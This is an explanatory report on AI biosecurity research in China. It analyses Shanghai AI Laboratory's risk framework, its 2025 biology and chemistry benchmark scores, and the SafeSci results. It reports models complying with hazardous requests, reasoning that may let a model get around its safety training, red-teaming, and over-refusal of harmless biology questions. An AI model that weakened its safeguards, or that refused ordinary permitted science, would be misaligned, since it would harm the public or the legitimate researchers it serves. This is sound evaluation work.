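# AI biosecurity research in China and the role of Shanghai AI Laboratory

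## Biological risk from AI and the organisations that study it in China

AI biosecurity is the study of how artificial intelligence could help someone cause harm with a pathogen or toxin, and how to make that harder. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. For example, research that helps a vaccine maker anticipate how a virus will change could also help someone alter the virus deliberately, and AI systems that speed up such research help both.

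Researchers in the field usually study biological uplift, the added ability that AI gives a person in a biological task. Chinese institutions now publish on it, and some senior Chinese scientists discuss it in public. Zhang Yaqin, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said in a December 2025 lecture that the threat of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse of AI had already risen from "low" to "medium", according to a spring 2026 report in the newsletter AI Safety in China.

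### Two routes to biological risk

One biological risk comes from general-purpose models, the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. These models can explain a method in plain words, combine findings from many papers, and suggest why an experiment failed. Early sceptics replied that anyone with a search engine already had the same information. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, disagrees. He argues in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that someone who searches for the pieces one by one will probably miss some, while a chatbot returns them already assembled.

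AI models do well, at least on written tests. OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since overtaken, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a think tank's briefing on the expert review of the same name. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a survey of the field for the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic rated their own newer models, announced in April 2026. Both companies expected these models to meaningfully help users with some technical background, but not to match an expert's help in developing a novel catastrophic weapon.

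The other route is through biological design tools. Developers train these tools on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences. The tools typically produce a predicted structure, a proposed sequence or a score, whereas a chatbot would produce an explanation. For example, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design complete viral genomes. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that sixteen of the designs became working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people.

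Most such tools are of little use to an attacker. RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 as "Red", for high concern, and 15 as "Amber", for closer case-by-case review. Teran notes that the large biological models still generalise poorly to cases unlike their training data and are weak at predicting the effects of viral mutations.

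*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, distinguishes two kinds of danger. AI may lower barriers to entry by letting more people use existing capabilities, as when a chatbot guides a beginner through a known technique. It may also raise the ceiling of harm by letting skilled people do things nobody could do before, as a design tool used by a trained biologist could in principle.

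Until recently, design tools were too difficult for most chatbot users. A user has to know which tool suits the task, prepare the inputs, work from a command line, often write custom scripts, and interpret the technical output. AI agents are starting to take over that work. An agent is a general model connected to memory, planning and external software so that it can carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

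*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested seven leading models on two kinds of task. The first tested whether the models knew which tool fits which job. Many scored at or near 80% on plain questions, but every model was less accurate when the researchers embedded the question in a realistic research scenario. Refusals do not explain the drop, because accuracy fell even for models that answered nearly everything. In the second task, the agents had to run two real tools on simple exercises. They often succeeded, but most could not do so consistently, and the failures frequently came from mishandling data or making errors while working unsupervised.

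Adding more biological detail to the instructions did not reliably improve the agents' work, so even a knowledgeable attacker may struggle to predict what will help. Lee and colleagues also found that the closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, frequently declined tasks that looked risky, either because the model refused or because an external filter blocked the request. This is particularly relevant to China, where many leading developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A filter on the developer's own servers has no effect on copies running elsewhere.

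### The steps between knowledge and harm

To cause harm on a large scale, a person would need to know what to attempt and have a design, whether copied from nature or new. They would also need materials, equipment and the skill to make things work in a wet lab, a laboratory that handles physical biological material. Much of that skill comes from practice rather than reading. Finally, they would have to release the result in a way that has the intended effect. General models are most directly relevant to knowledge, and design tools to design, but neither supplies physical materials.

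A large gain at one stage can add little to an attacker's overall chance of success. For illustration, if an attacker had an independent 50% chance of passing each of the five stages, the chance of passing all five would be about 3%. An AI model that guaranteed success at the knowledge stage would double that to about 6%. If the chance of success at the laboratory stage were only 1%, the same model would still double the total, but from about 0.06% to 0.13%. The model would not improve the chances of an attacker who already had the knowledge.

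In practice, the stages are not independent. A better design is worthless to a person who cannot build it, but a model that diagnoses failed experiments helps with laboratory skill as well as knowledge, and an agent that keeps a long project organised might help a little at every stage. The number of people trying also matters. In an essay quoted by Transformer, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that powerful AI would give expert-level intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people, of whom there may be many. The reply in the same article is that successful biological attacks have been exceedingly rare, partly because motive seldom coincides with deep expertise and resources. Both points can be true, because Amodei's worry is that AI would weaken the unplanned safeguard that the need for expertise provides.

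The best evidence would come from trials in which beginners attempt real laboratory work with and without AI. Teran considers such trials much more informative than written benchmarks, and describes the early results as mixed. She says the gap between what AI can compute and what a laboratory can physically carry out remains "a significant constraint". Automation is narrowing this gap in places. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated facility belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. But most such facilities can automate only one particular workflow and cannot switch between tasks as a human researcher does. Over the next two to five years, however, Teran forecasts that systems that design, test and retrain in a continuous loop might remove the need for hands-on expertise altogether.

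A high score on a biology test is therefore evidence about the early stages of the chain, but how much evidence it provides about the later stages is disputed. Much of the Chinese work consists of such tests.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute. Shanghai's acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled it on 11 July 2020 at the city's annual World AI Conference (He 2020, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*). The laboratory calls itself "a national-level new-type research institute" (China University Jobs, *About Shanghai AI Laboratory*), a term for the publicly supported institutes that China has built up alongside its universities and technology companies. MERICS, a German think tank on China, says in its *Profile* that large companies drive AI development in the United States, whereas state-backed laboratories like Shanghai's are among the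 frontrunners in China.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's director and chief scientist is Zhou Bowen, who previously worked at IBM and then ran AI research at the online retailer JD.com. His Tsinghua University page (*Bowen Zhou*) dates his appointment as director to April 2024, while MERICS gives July 2024. Tang Xiao'ou was an earlier director, according to an announcement by the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2021). In his first speech as director at the World AI Conference, Zhou called for a larger share of AI investment to go to safety. He also favours building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and told TIME (*Zhou Bowen*, 2026) that safety "is not a brake on AI innovation".

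The same outlook shapes the laboratory's safety group, the Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI. In *Towards AI-45° Law* (December 2024), Yang, Lu and colleagues proposed that capability and safety should advance together. The name comes from a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, where balanced progress follows the 45-degree line. The principle does not specify how to measure either axis. The Center has since tested models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Chen, Lu and colleagues assessed models in seven areas of risk, including biological and chemical misuse. Students from three Shanghai universities have also done red-teaming at the laboratory, deliberately trying to make widely used models fail, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025).

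The laboratory also builds models. Its model family is called Intern in English and *shusheng* ("scholar") in Chinese, and includes an open-source series that works with both images and text. In July 2026 it launched a new version of its Intern platform for scientific research. Fan and Jiang (2026), in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, a Chinese-language interview with Zhou, describe the platform as covering the whole process from research hypothesis to physical experiment. The interview presents it as a tool to help scientists. But biosecurity researchers watch for tools that make it easier to turn an idea into an experiment, so the laboratory has reason to study its own products as closely as other people's.

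Shanghai AI Laboratory both develops and evaluates models, which is an advantage because the people who write its tests understand how models work and have the computing power to run the tests. But it has a conflict of interest when it assesses its own models or those of its rivals. Western companies also have a conflict of interest when they assess their own models. The usual remedy is for an independent group to repeat the tests.

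### Other Chinese organisations

Concordia AI comes closest to being an independent evaluator. The social enterprise, founded by Brian Tse, works on AI safety and governance and has offices in Beijing and Singapore. It publishes a yearly report on AI safety in China and runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models from many developers. The platform's second version went live in July 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. One of its researchers, Kwan Yee Ng, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

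The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a non-profit research institute with government support. Like Shanghai AI Laboratory, it develops and evaluates AI models. Tianjin University's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy approaches the subject from biology. It is best known for its part in the 2021 Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct, so it has experience with laboratories and biological arms control that AI institutes tend to lack.

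Two other organisations have closer ties to the state. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added misuse in dangerous domains to its AI safety benchmark in February 2026, but according to AI Safety in China, the tests scheduled for the first half of the year covered only part of the updated benchmark. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network that represents China abroad, roughly as national AI safety institutes do for other countries. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that the government backs the association mainly because it wants to take part in international discussions, and that there may be a tension with Beijing's priority of economic growth.

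The models people use come from companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi). Zhipu AI and ByteDance are other large developers. These companies' models are no longer far behind the leading ones. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026) reported that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's most advanced model on a widely watched coding leaderboard within a day of its release in July 2026.

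Shanghai AI Laboratory can test DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models once they are public and publish the results, but other companies make those models. The laboratory is not a regulator. Its risk framework does not bind those companies, and it cannot delay their releases. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and several others signed a separate safety pledge in December 2024. China Media Project warns against treating that pledge as proof that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety have converged.

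Any influence the laboratory has over other developers comes largely through technical standards. In March 2026 TC260, the committee that drafts China's national cybersecurity standards, set up a working group on AI safety chaired by Zhou. The four vice-chairs come from state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) gives the group's membership as 89 organisations. At the group's first meeting Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. The six priorities that TC260 published days later include AI agents, safety guardrails and data protection, but biological misuse is not listed as a separate priority.

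## Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework and its 2025 test of biological and chemical risk

Biological misuse has a firmer place in Shanghai AI Laboratory's work than in TC260's priorities. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI released version 1.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guideline for companies that build general-purpose models. It covers identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing and evaluating models, mitigation and governance. Zhou Bowen announced it at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI, in its newsletter about the conference, *Special Edition* (2025), calls the framework China's first comprehensive one for severe risks from general-purpose models, though it is describing its own work.

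Chen and colleagues posted their report on the tests the same week, on 22 July 2025, and revised it on 26 July, the day the conference opened. Concordia AI's technical staff contributed to that report too, so Concordia AI cannot serve as an outside check on either document.

Most of the recorded praise comes from people close to the project. Zhou's publication page at Tsinghua describes the report by Chen and colleagues as "Adopted by international AI safety institutions", without naming any. At the 2025 conference, Huo Fupeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, singled out the laboratory's AI-45° Law as a leading domestic example of thinking about frontier safety. His praise was for the principle and is not evidence of the quality of the biological tests.

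### From the AI-45° Law to three zones

Zhou first presented the AI-45° Law, the idea that safety should improve as fast as capability, at the 2024 conference. Yang and colleagues wrote it up that December. They complain that developers mostly add safety measures after building a model and finding its weaknesses, and that each measure fixes only one problem in one kind of system. Red-teaming, for example, uncovers particular flaws but cannot cover every threat. They use the term "crippled AI" for the resulting systems, which are powerful but fragile.

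A model in the lower right corner of Yang and colleagues' graph is very capable and poorly safeguarded. They put the red lines there, for outcomes that could be catastrophic and irreversible. The five red lines come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. They cover autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with developing weapons (including biological ones), cyberattacks, and deception. A yellow line gives early warning that a model is getting close to a red line. Models that have not reached the yellow line need only basic testing, and models past it need stricter safety measures. Yang and colleagues compare this to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which also ties safeguards to capability.

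The 2025 report turns the lines into three zones, and Chen and colleagues say what each one requires of a developer:

- **Green:** the developer can deploy the model routinely, with continuous monitoring.
- **Yellow:** the developer should strengthen its mitigations and control deployment.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

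The yellow zone suits open-weight models poorly because a developer cannot control how people deploy copies they have already downloaded. A yellow rating for those models is useful mainly before release, but Chen and colleagues tested models that were already available.

Chen and colleagues had to choose their own measures of capability and safety, and in doing so changed the idea somewhat. In the original graph, a more capable model must be safer to stay near the 45-degree line. In their report, the yellow lines for biology and chemistry are fixed safety scores for every model, regardless of capability. The report plots capability against safety, but a model's distance from the 45-degree line does not affect its zone.

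Chen and colleagues also give no number for the biological red line. They define red lines as unacceptable outcomes, and for biology and chemistry they propose figures only for the yellow lines. Their main finding, that no model crossed a red line, is therefore much weaker in biology than it sounds, because no score would have counted as crossing one. They acknowledge the same problem in their cyber tests, where they say that current benchmarks are not realistic enough to judge the red line and that experts would have to make the final decision.

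### Who might misuse a model, and for what

The framework analyses each risk in three parts: the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. Chen and colleagues call this E-T-C analysis. Roughly, a developer asks under what conditions people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what capabilities the model would need for that misuse to work.

For biology, they begin with four kinds of user, which they take from a 2024 analysis by Rose and colleagues:

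- Moderately capable groups have hundreds of researchers, PhD-level skills and good facilities.
- Somewhat capable groups have tens of researchers with narrower expertise, and perhaps a university laboratory.
- Highly skilled individuals have postdoctoral expertise in a specific field but limited facilities.
- Novices have less than an undergraduate's knowledge of biology and only basic equipment at home.

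They then describe three ways AI could add to the danger. It could make known agents easier to obtain, help someone make an existing agent more harmful, or speed up the development of a new one. They divide an attack into six stages (ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification) and pick two capabilities to test. The first, expert-level scientific knowledge and reasoning, helps mostly with ideation and design. The second, troubleshooting laboratory work, helps mostly with the build stage, where practical skill is often the main barrier.

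The expected benefit differs between users. Rose and colleagues' experts hypothesised that troubleshooting help would give "significant" uplift to novices, highly skilled individuals and somewhat capable groups, and moderate uplift to the best-resourced groups. They expected scientific knowledge to give moderate uplift to novices and considerable uplift to the other three. These ratings are expert judgements about what improved models might do and were not derived from benchmark scores, so a developer cannot use them to work out how high a score has to be before a novice gains anything.

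The categories have also changed in a way that matters for China. The biology chapter uses "deployment environment" for the four kinds of user and "threat source" for the three scenarios. "Deployment environment" would naturally include whether a model is open-weight or sits behind a company's filters. The report labels each model as open or proprietary, but the label does not affect the scores or the lines. Two models with identical scores therefore fall in the same zone even if anyone can strip the safeguards from one of them.

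### The models and the tests

Chen and colleagues tested 18 models, all available by 10 July 2025. Eight are Chinese: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and six from Alibaba's Qwen family, including QwQ-32b. The other ten are four of Meta's Llama models, one Mistral model, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirteen of the 18 are open-weight. The test did not include Shanghai AI Laboratory's own Intern models, so the laboratory avoided evaluating its own work but also published no biological scores for those models here.

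Some of these are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Five of the 18 have a setting that turns this "thinking" on or off. Chen and colleagues tested three of those five with it on and with it off, which brought the total to 21 sets of results.

The yellow lines for biology depend on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Size | What it measures | Human expert score |
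|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench | 800 cases | Finding the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail | 38.4% |
| ProtocolQA | Part of LAB-Bench, a set of over 2,400 questions | Troubleshooting protocols, multiple choice | 79.0% |
| WMDP-Biology | 1,273 questions | Knowledge that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | 60.5% |
| Proteotoxicity Prediction | 510 questions | Judging whether a protein is toxic | None given |
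| HarmfulQA (biology) | 297 questions | Refusing openly dangerous questions | Not applicable |
| SOSBench-Biology | 600 prompts | Refusing more elaborate dangerous requests | Not applicable |

The "experts" in these comparisons were less qualified than the word suggests. Those for BioLP-Bench needed at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and hands-on laboratory experience. The WMDP-Biology figure comes from two specialists who answered without outside resources over at most a week. A model that beats them is impressive, but that falls short of matching a leading virologist.

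Chen and colleagues also ran five other parts of LAB-Bench, which cover searching the literature and databases, reading sequences and planning molecular cloning. Every model scored below the experts on all five. Three models tied for the best score on the cloning tasks, with 45.5% against 60% for experts. However, Chen and colleagues gave the models no external tools, and four of the five parts are meant for models that have them. These results feed into the capability scores and do not affect the zones directly.

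### Biology results

The table gives the published percentages for eight of the models. Higher scores mean more ability in the first four columns and more refusals in the last two. Claude 4 Sonnet ran without thinking, and the others ran in their standard or thinking mode.

| Model | BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA | WMDP-Biology | Toxicity | HarmfulQA refusals | SOSBench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
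| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.8 | 87.7 | 91.0 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.6 | 63.9 | 83.0 | 72.2 | 93.6 | 87.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.3 | 73.2 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 89.9 | 95.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.0 | 69.4 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 42.1 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9 | 76.9 | 86.3 | 88.4 | 84.5 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.4 | 48.1 | 84.4 | 66.7 | 54.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen-3-32b | 18.9 | 63.0 | 83.4 | 86.4 | 35.7 | 19.0 |
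| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3 | 46.3 | 71.6 | 48.0 | 100 | 74.0 |

o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet beat the human experts at finding errors on BioLP-Bench. No model beat the experts on ProtocolQA, but DeepSeek-R1 came within 2.1 points of their score.

DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched the experts on the multiple-choice troubleshooting test, but scored 17.5 points below them on BioLP-Bench, where it had to find the mistake itself. A failed experiment in a real laboratory doesn't come with a list of possible explanations, so BioLP-Bench is probably closer to the help an inexperienced person would need. But BioLP-Bench uses a written protocol with a deliberate error. A real experiment can fail because of a contaminated sample or an unsteady hand, and the person may not notice or report the detail that matters.

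WMDP-Biology is no longer very informative. Every model scored above the expert baseline, including the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, which beat the experts by 11 points. The same model scored only 2.3% on BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can diagnose a failed protocol. Chen and colleagues conclude that hazardous knowledge may be readily accessible across current models, but a high WMDP-Biology score is little evidence that a model could help with the later stages of an attack.

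Refusal rates vary far more. On SOSBench-Biology, every proprietary model refused more than half of the dangerous requests. Of the eight Chinese models, only DeepSeek-R1 did so, refusing just over half. Several of the Qwen models refused fewer than one in five. All the proprietary models here are American, so the test cannot separate the effect of a model's country of origin from the effect of how it was released. The open-weight models from Meta and Mistral refused between 18.0% and 74.0% of requests, which suggests that refusal depends heavily on how much effort each developer put into it.

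Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning may undermine safeguards, but their results are mixed. Qwen-3-32b refused 79.1% of the HarmfulQA questions with thinking off and 35.7% with it on. On SOSBench-Biology, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusal rate rose from 67.9% to 95.6% with thinking on. Thinking may give a model a chance to apply its safety training or to reason its way around it, depending on how it was trained.

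### Chemistry results

The chemistry tests follow the same plan, with three benchmarks for knowledge and two for refusal. All the models beat the expert baseline of 43.3% on WMDP-Chemistry, a set of 408 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 79.4%. They did much worse on ChemBench's 675 questions about toxicity and safety, where the top score was 47.7%. On a separate test of predicting whether molecules are toxic, the highest score was 62.9%.

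Half of the 18 models refused fewer than 10% of the dangerous chemistry questions in HarmfulQA, and Qwen-2.5-72b refused 1.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that chemical safeguards are weaker than biological ones. This may well be true, but the results on the other refusal test, SOSBench, were rather different. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 29.5% of the HarmfulQA chemistry questions and 93.9% of the SOSBench ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 4.2% and 75.4%, respectively.

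These large gaps in refusal rates may arise because the models detect danger in SOSBench's wording but miss it in HarmfulQA's. Many of the HarmfulQA questions may also concern chemicals that developers consider acceptable to discuss, in which case a low refusal rate would partly reflect a disagreement about what is harmful. Testing these explanations would require reading the questions and answers. Refusal rates also do not measure whether an answer was correct, or useful to anyone planning harm.

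### From scores to a zone: DeepSeek-R1

To place models in zones, Chen and colleagues combine the results into safety scores, where a higher score means a safer model. There is one for troubleshooting, one for hazardous biological knowledge and one for chemistry. Ability counts against a model and refusal counts in its favour. A model enters the yellow zone when its score falls below the line. (The report sometimes says that models "exceed" a threshold when it means that they have gone past it in the dangerous direction.)

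DeepSeek-R1 shows how this works. Its troubleshooting score is the average of its error rates on the two protocol tests. It got 79.1% of BioLP-Bench and 23.1% of ProtocolQA wrong, so its safety score is

(79.1 + 23.1) / 2 = 51.1.

Chen and colleagues set the yellow line at the error rate human experts would have, 41.3%, which is the average of 61.6% and 21.0%. DeepSeek-R1's error rate is almost ten percentage points higher, so on this measure it is in the green zone.

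For hazardous knowledge, the score averages four numbers: the error rates on WMDP-Biology and toxicity prediction, and the refusal rates on HarmfulQA and SOSBench-Biology. For DeepSeek-R1 this gives

(13.7 + 11.6 + 84.5 + 50.4) / 4 = 40.1.

The yellow line is the score of an imaginary model that matches the experts on WMDP-Biology, gets 80% on toxicity prediction, and refuses 80% of the requests in each refusal test:

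(39.5 + 20 + 80 + 80) / 4 = 54.9, which the report rounds to 55.

DeepSeek-R1 falls about 15 points short, which puts it in the yellow zone. Under the framework, its developer should therefore strengthen safeguards and control deployment. Anyone could download the model by July 2025.

The same formulas give these scores for the eight models in the earlier table:

| Model | Troubleshooting (line: 41.3) | Biological knowledge (line: 55) | Chemical knowledge (line: 51.3) |
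|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 49.0 | 51.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 45.8 | 56.5 | 47.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.3 | 52.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.8 | 33.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.3 | 29.2 | 34.9 |
| Qwen-3-32b | 59.1 | 21.2 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7 | 63.6 | 68.1 |

None of the 18 models falls below the troubleshooting line, but 16 fall below the biological knowledge line and 17 below the chemical one. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest and least capable models in the test, is the only one in the green zone on all three.

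Chen and colleagues say they cannot rule out that most models are in the yellow zone, but their reasons differ between troubleshooting and hazardous knowledge. In troubleshooting, all the measured scores are green, but a determined user might get more out of the models than the testers did. In hazardous knowledge, most of the scores are already yellow, but the threshold may be in the wrong place.

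### Problems with the scoring

The knowledge score averages a measure of what a model knows with a measure of how often it refuses dangerous requests, though neither substitutes for the other. A model that knew everything and refused every dangerous request would score 50, in the yellow zone, and so would a model that knew nothing and refused nothing. A developer could not tell from the score which of the two it had built.

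Averaging also means that a model can be rated green without reaching the 80% refusal rates that the report describes as minimums. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with thinking) and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 80% on both refusal tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still rated yellow because it scored so high on biology knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B was rated green because its knowledge scores were lower, even though it refused just 74.0% of the SOSBench requests.

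This becomes a bigger problem as models improve. At its current knowledge scores, DeepSeek-R1 would need to refuse about 97% of the dangerous requests across the two tests to reach the green zone. A model with perfect knowledge scores could not reach it at any refusal rate. That may be appropriate, since a very knowledgeable model is a bigger worry if its safeguards fail. In that case, though, the yellow line is mostly a capability threshold, and it would be clearer to say so and report refusals separately.

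The safety score for troubleshooting has a related problem. It is the model's error rate, so it does not account for safeguards. Chen and colleagues find that more capable models tend to have lower safety scores and suggest a possible trade-off between capability and safety. Some pattern like this was bound to appear, because models that are good at biology in general will tend to make fewer mistakes with protocols. A developer could not improve this score by vetting users, or by any other measure that left the model's answers unchanged. Making the model worse at ordinary laboratory work could improve the score, but it would also make the model less useful to the scientists who are most of its legitimate users.

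Some results depend on numbers that Chen and colleagues chose provisionally. They had no expert baseline for toxicity prediction, so they used 80%. Using 70% would raise the knowledge line to 57.4 and move Claude 4 Sonnet into the yellow zone, while using 90% would lower it to 52.4 and move Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the green. In chemistry, o4-mini misses the line by about 0.3 points. Most of the Chinese models are so far below the knowledge lines that a small adjustment wouldn't bring them above, so I trust the broad pattern much more than the result for any model near a line.

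### The missing threat modelling

Chen and colleagues call their yellow lines a preliminary reference and say that setting informative ones would require in-depth threat modelling. This means working out which step is hardest for a particular kind of user pursuing a particular route to harm, and how much a model would help with that step. Expert-level troubleshooting could greatly help a novice who has the materials but keeps failing at the bench, while it might add little for a group that already employs dozens of PhD biologists. The report describes both kinds of user but applies the same yellow line to both.

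The written tests probably understate the danger in some ways. Chen and colleagues ran almost all of them once, without tools, and made little effort to draw out each model's best performance. They left out three capabilities because no standard benchmarks existed: doing biological research autonomously, operating specialised biological tools, and combining many biological abilities in one general biological model. They also had no access to more hazardous private question sets, such as the Virology Capabilities Test.

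In other ways, the tests may overstate the risk. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which GPT-4 answered 60–75% of WMDP questions correctly, while a range of models gave people no significant advantage over a control group using only the internet. A model can therefore do well on WMDP without making its users noticeably more capable. Those studies used older models, so they do not settle the question for newer ones, but they show why a benchmark score should be checked with a human trial, which the 2025 report does not include.

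The scores are still useful for screening. A model that fails most troubleshooting questions is unlikely to be much help at the build stage, and a model that answers most of SOSBench's dangerous requests has weak safeguards regardless of the user's skill. Chen and colleagues say that automated tests can help developers decide when a fuller evaluation is worthwhile, and by their results, it was for nearly every model they tested.

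### Version 1.5

The February 2026 update, version 1.5 of the report (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), did not provide that fuller evaluation. It covers cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and development, and self-replication. Its overview of risks still includes the biological and chemical experiments, but it has no section of new results for them or for collusion between AI agents, the other remaining area from 2025.

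The update uses 13 newer models, available by 31 January 2026. They include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and eight models from Chinese companies. Five of those companies had no model in the 2025 test: Moonshot AI, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and Tencent. Neither version of the report gives a biological score for any of their models.

The gap is hard to reconcile with the reasons Liu and colleagues give for updating the report. They cite large improvements in reasoning and coding, and agents that plan and use tools on their own, including in scientific research. They add that in late 2025 open-weight models accounted for about a third of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. These changes are at least as relevant to biology as to persuasion. Three models were already within six points of the troubleshooting line in 2025, so a fairly modest improvement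 would have taken their successors past it.

Version 1.5 also tests ways to reduce risk, which the 2025 biology chapter did not. One method cut models' scores for shifting opinions by up to 62.36% without reducing their general capabilities. The report tests no equivalent for biology, so developers whose models landed in the yellow zone in 2025 still have no evidence from it about which safeguards would move them out of that zone.

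Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers and covers biological and chemical risks separately, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a post introducing the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025. Concordia AI argues there that developers' own assessments lack standardisation and independent verification, and that one-off outside tests miss changes over time. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, but this finding was not specific to biology.

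## Chinese benchmarks and the 2026 biosecurity preprint

Shanghai AI Laboratory's February 2026 risk report gave no new biology scores, but a month later *SafeSci* (Zhu, Tian et al., 2026) reported a much larger test of how models respond to dangerous scientific questions. The study, done in collaboration with the laboratory, tested 24 models, including the laboratory's own Intern-S1 and Intern-S1-Mini. In July, a team led by the laboratory used some of the same questions to test whether models' safeguards would withstand deliberate attack. That team's paper, a preprint posted before peer review, has drawn a complaint to the server that hosts it.

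### How SafeSci scores an answer

SafeSci consists of a benchmark of about 250,000 questions and a separate set of 1.5 million examples for training models to be safer. The questions cover chemistry, biology, medicine, materials, engineering, physics and psychology. The biology part deals with toxic proteins, gene sequences, genetic diseases, pathogens and laboratory safety.

Zhu and colleagues generated over 90% of the questions by inserting facts from scientific databases, such as the toxicity of a protein, into more than 15,000 question templates. For material that doesn't fit a template, such as textbooks, one AI agent wrote a question and copied the answer word for word from the source, and a second agent checked the pair.

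They then divided the questions into "safety knowledge" and "safety risk". A model should correctly answer knowledge questions, such as one about the conditions in which a pathogen spreads, and refuse risk requests, such as one to make the pathogen spread more easily. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy on multiple-choice and true/false questions for knowledge, and the "safety rate", the share of requests that the model refused, for risk. They also asked models to generate molecules and sequences, and measured how closely the results resembled known ones.

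Each model answered 3,000 questions drawn at random from the full benchmark, and the researchers repeated this five times. They also counted how often each model refused harmless questions, which they call over-refusal. Most safety benchmarks would be more useful if they also measured over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety rate.

### Results in biology

The table gives the biology results for 11 of the 24 models, as percentages. The last column is the refusal rate for harmful questions minus the rate for harmless ones, which shows how well a model distinguishes the two. Zhu and colleagues do not calculate this difference.

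| Model | Correct answers (knowledge) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless questions refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, non-reasoning | 17 | 93 | 15 | 78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37 | 85 | 15 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26 | 75 | 13 | 62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57 | 93 | 45 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 55 | 10 | 45 |
| GLM-4-32B | 59 | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45 | 44 | 7 | 37 |
| Intern-S1 | 71 | 43 | 7 | 36 |
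| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 9 | 100 | 89 | 11 |
| Intern-S1-Mini | 44 | 25 | 26 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 87 | 93 | −6 |

The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was the safest model in the test on harmful requests, but it also refused 89% of the harmless biology questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused harmless questions slightly more often than harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate certain words, such as the names of viruses, with refusal. This would explain why over-refusal is worst in biology, where much of the benchmark comes from pathogen data.

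The open-weight models rarely refused harmless questions, but they refused only 14% to 63% of harmful biology requests, depending on the model, compared with 42% to 100% for the closed models. Larger models tended to have more knowledge, but they did not reliably refuse harmful requests more often.

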